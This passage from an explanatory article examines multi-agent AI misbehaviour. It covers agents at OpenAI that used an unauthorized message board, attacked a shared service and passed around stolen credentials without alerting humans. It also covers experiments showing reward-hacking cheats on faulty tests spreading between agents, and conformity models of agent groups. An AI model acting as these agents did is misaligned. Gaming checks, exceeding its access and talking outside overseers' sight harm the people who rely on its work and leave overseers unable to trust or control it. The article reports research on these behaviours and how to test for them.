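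On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox for messages on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and this time it spread. Copies facing the same crowded board may well think of the same solution, so a forecaster might predict the idea more easily than when it will catch on. METR also observed that newcomers understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because the writers were copies of the same model or similar ones.

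Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person under false pretences. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

These findings come from a short investigation, for which the investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Because the transcripts were so long, METR left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and it warns that the agents made errors.

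METR did not study how the behaviour arose. OpenAI's review found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of practice with the official collaboration tool. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. The overall rate did not reveal this change, just as the total number of passes did not reveal the improvement in DeepMind's simulated soccer.

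There were also warnings outside the training data. In May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. In late June, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents using a message board, but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. The general kind of behaviour was therefore foreseeable by July, even if its scale and target were not.

It is harder to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have both attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway and led others to join in.

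### How cheating spreads

Controlled experiments can separate these two explanations because the researcher decides what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions before collecting data.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the test, or cheat by making the faulty test pass. In many conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions.

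In teams whose records came from live teammates, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison could exaggerate the influence of teammates, since some problems may tempt several agents to cheat independently. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

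| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One accepted cheat by a teammate | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Part of the increase from 7 per cent thus came from a single sentence about how acceptance worked, before any agent had seen a cheat. Teammates still had a large effect. In the experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats, cheating rose from 44 per cent with none to 96 per cent with one.

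Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copied cheats. Acceptance of a cheat may act as permission, and many agents gave it as their reason for copying. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, so the changes in labels are better evidence. A cheat also shows an agent a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, Vaid set one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second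 problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rules. A forecast based on one problem can therefore fail on another, even with the same model.

Warnings reduced cheating most when they came early. When the honest agents in the networks warned that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 per cent. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

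The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, because Hu, Ghahremani and co-workers found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start and spread without a researcher's help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the checker accept false proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs.

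### Whether one copy can stand for many

Shared weights might make groups easier to forecast, since a researcher can measure one copy and apply the result to all of them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tried this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They showed an agent what the rest of its group supported and asked which opinion it supported itself. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed

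P(m) = ½ [ tanh( β(m + h) ) + 1 ]

where m is the share of the group supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h its own preference. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

The group settles where its members' choices reproduce the existing split, so that m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is greater than 1 and h is small enough, this equation has solutions with a majority for either opinion, so a group can stay with the opinion its members would choose less often if the group were evenly divided. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, the group settles with about 94 per cent supporting it. With β still at 2, the group can remain stuck on the second opinion unless agents in an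 evenly divided group would choose the first more than about 74 per cent of the time.

De Marzo and colleagues checked the forecast by starting groups on the side their members did not prefer. The calculated boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned. They also added agents that never changed their opinion. On a question about gender classification, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after they left. On a question about renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

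In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied conventions by having pairs of agents repeatedly choose one of two words and gain points if they matched. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Larger groups can therefore be easier to predict, because chance early choices have less effect on the outcome.

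An agent's initial preference was a poor predictor of its group's eventual choice. Four models started with nearly identical preferences between the words "her" and "his", but with two of the models, groups settled on "her", and with the other two, they settled on "his". In other cases, interaction created a preference that individual agents did not have, or reversed the one they had.

Each reading of shared weights is therefore right about a different measurement. One copy is a good guide to many if researchers measure how it responds to the others, but how it behaves on its own can mislead them. Researchers can also record its responses only in the situations they think to include. The agents in these two studies chose between two given answers, whereas agents on the OpenAI message board could invent tools, roles and goals. Each invention changed what the other agents could do next, as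 new strategies did in hide-and-seek.

### What tests of single agents miss

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and an average error rate doesn't show how often they make them together. Suppose a single agent cheats on 7 per cent of problems. If each copy independently has a 7 per cent chance of cheating on each problem, a group of 16 will include at least one cheater on about 69 per cent of problems. If the copies all cheat on the same 7 per cent of problems, the group will include a cheater on only 7 per cent, but all 16 will cheat on those. Testers can distinguish these cases by giving a model the same problem many times.

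Tests that don't let agents see one another's graded work would miss the effect of seeing a cheat. If each agent in a group of 16 independently has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, and 94 per cent of teammates copy the first accepted cheat after seeing it, roughly 65 per cent of agents across many such groups will cheat in the next round. A tester who applied the 7 per cent rate to the whole group would expect only about one of the 16 agents to cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that tests of new models let agents see one another's graded work.

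Single-agent tests could have revealed some of the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident. On 8 May, during training, an agent with an impossible task had already tried to break into the shared service on its own. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason, so a short test would have underestimated the risk. But an agent tested alone could not have recruited other agents or obtained stolen credentials from them. METR judged that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, probably could not have achieved some of the group's results.

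Agents' behavior also depends on the test conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same benchmark. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public products. A group test with one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents behave under another.

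Group tests also cost more. Each team game in Sinishaw and colleagues' benchmark required four to ten model calls, and they could not afford to run the two strongest models through the full set.
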